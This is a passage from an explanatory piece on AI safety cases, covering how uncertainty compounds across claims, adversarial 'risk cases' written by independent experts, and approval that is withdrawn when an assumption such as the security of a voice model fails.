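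Breaking a claim into parts doesn't remove the need for judgement. If an argument depends on five independent claims and an evaluator is 95 percent sure of each, she should be only about 77 percent sure that all five are true (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). The argument alone therefore can't support a limit of 0.1 percent on the chance of a catastrophe, though that chance isn't necessarily 23 percent, since a false claim may do no harm. She can at least see which claim is weakest and ask for better evidence.

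A safety case can also leave out a danger, and the evaluator may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who examined the crash of a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would use both. Independent experts would write the risk case, and the evaluator would hear both sides, much as in a trial. This seems a good idea if the critics get enough money and access. A company with fifty people working on its safety case could otherwise easily answer two critics who had seen only the published documents.

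Approval would also last only while the evidence for it remained valid. For example, if someone steals the voice model, the assumption in step 3 is no longer true, and the auditor can withdraw approval before the first scam call.
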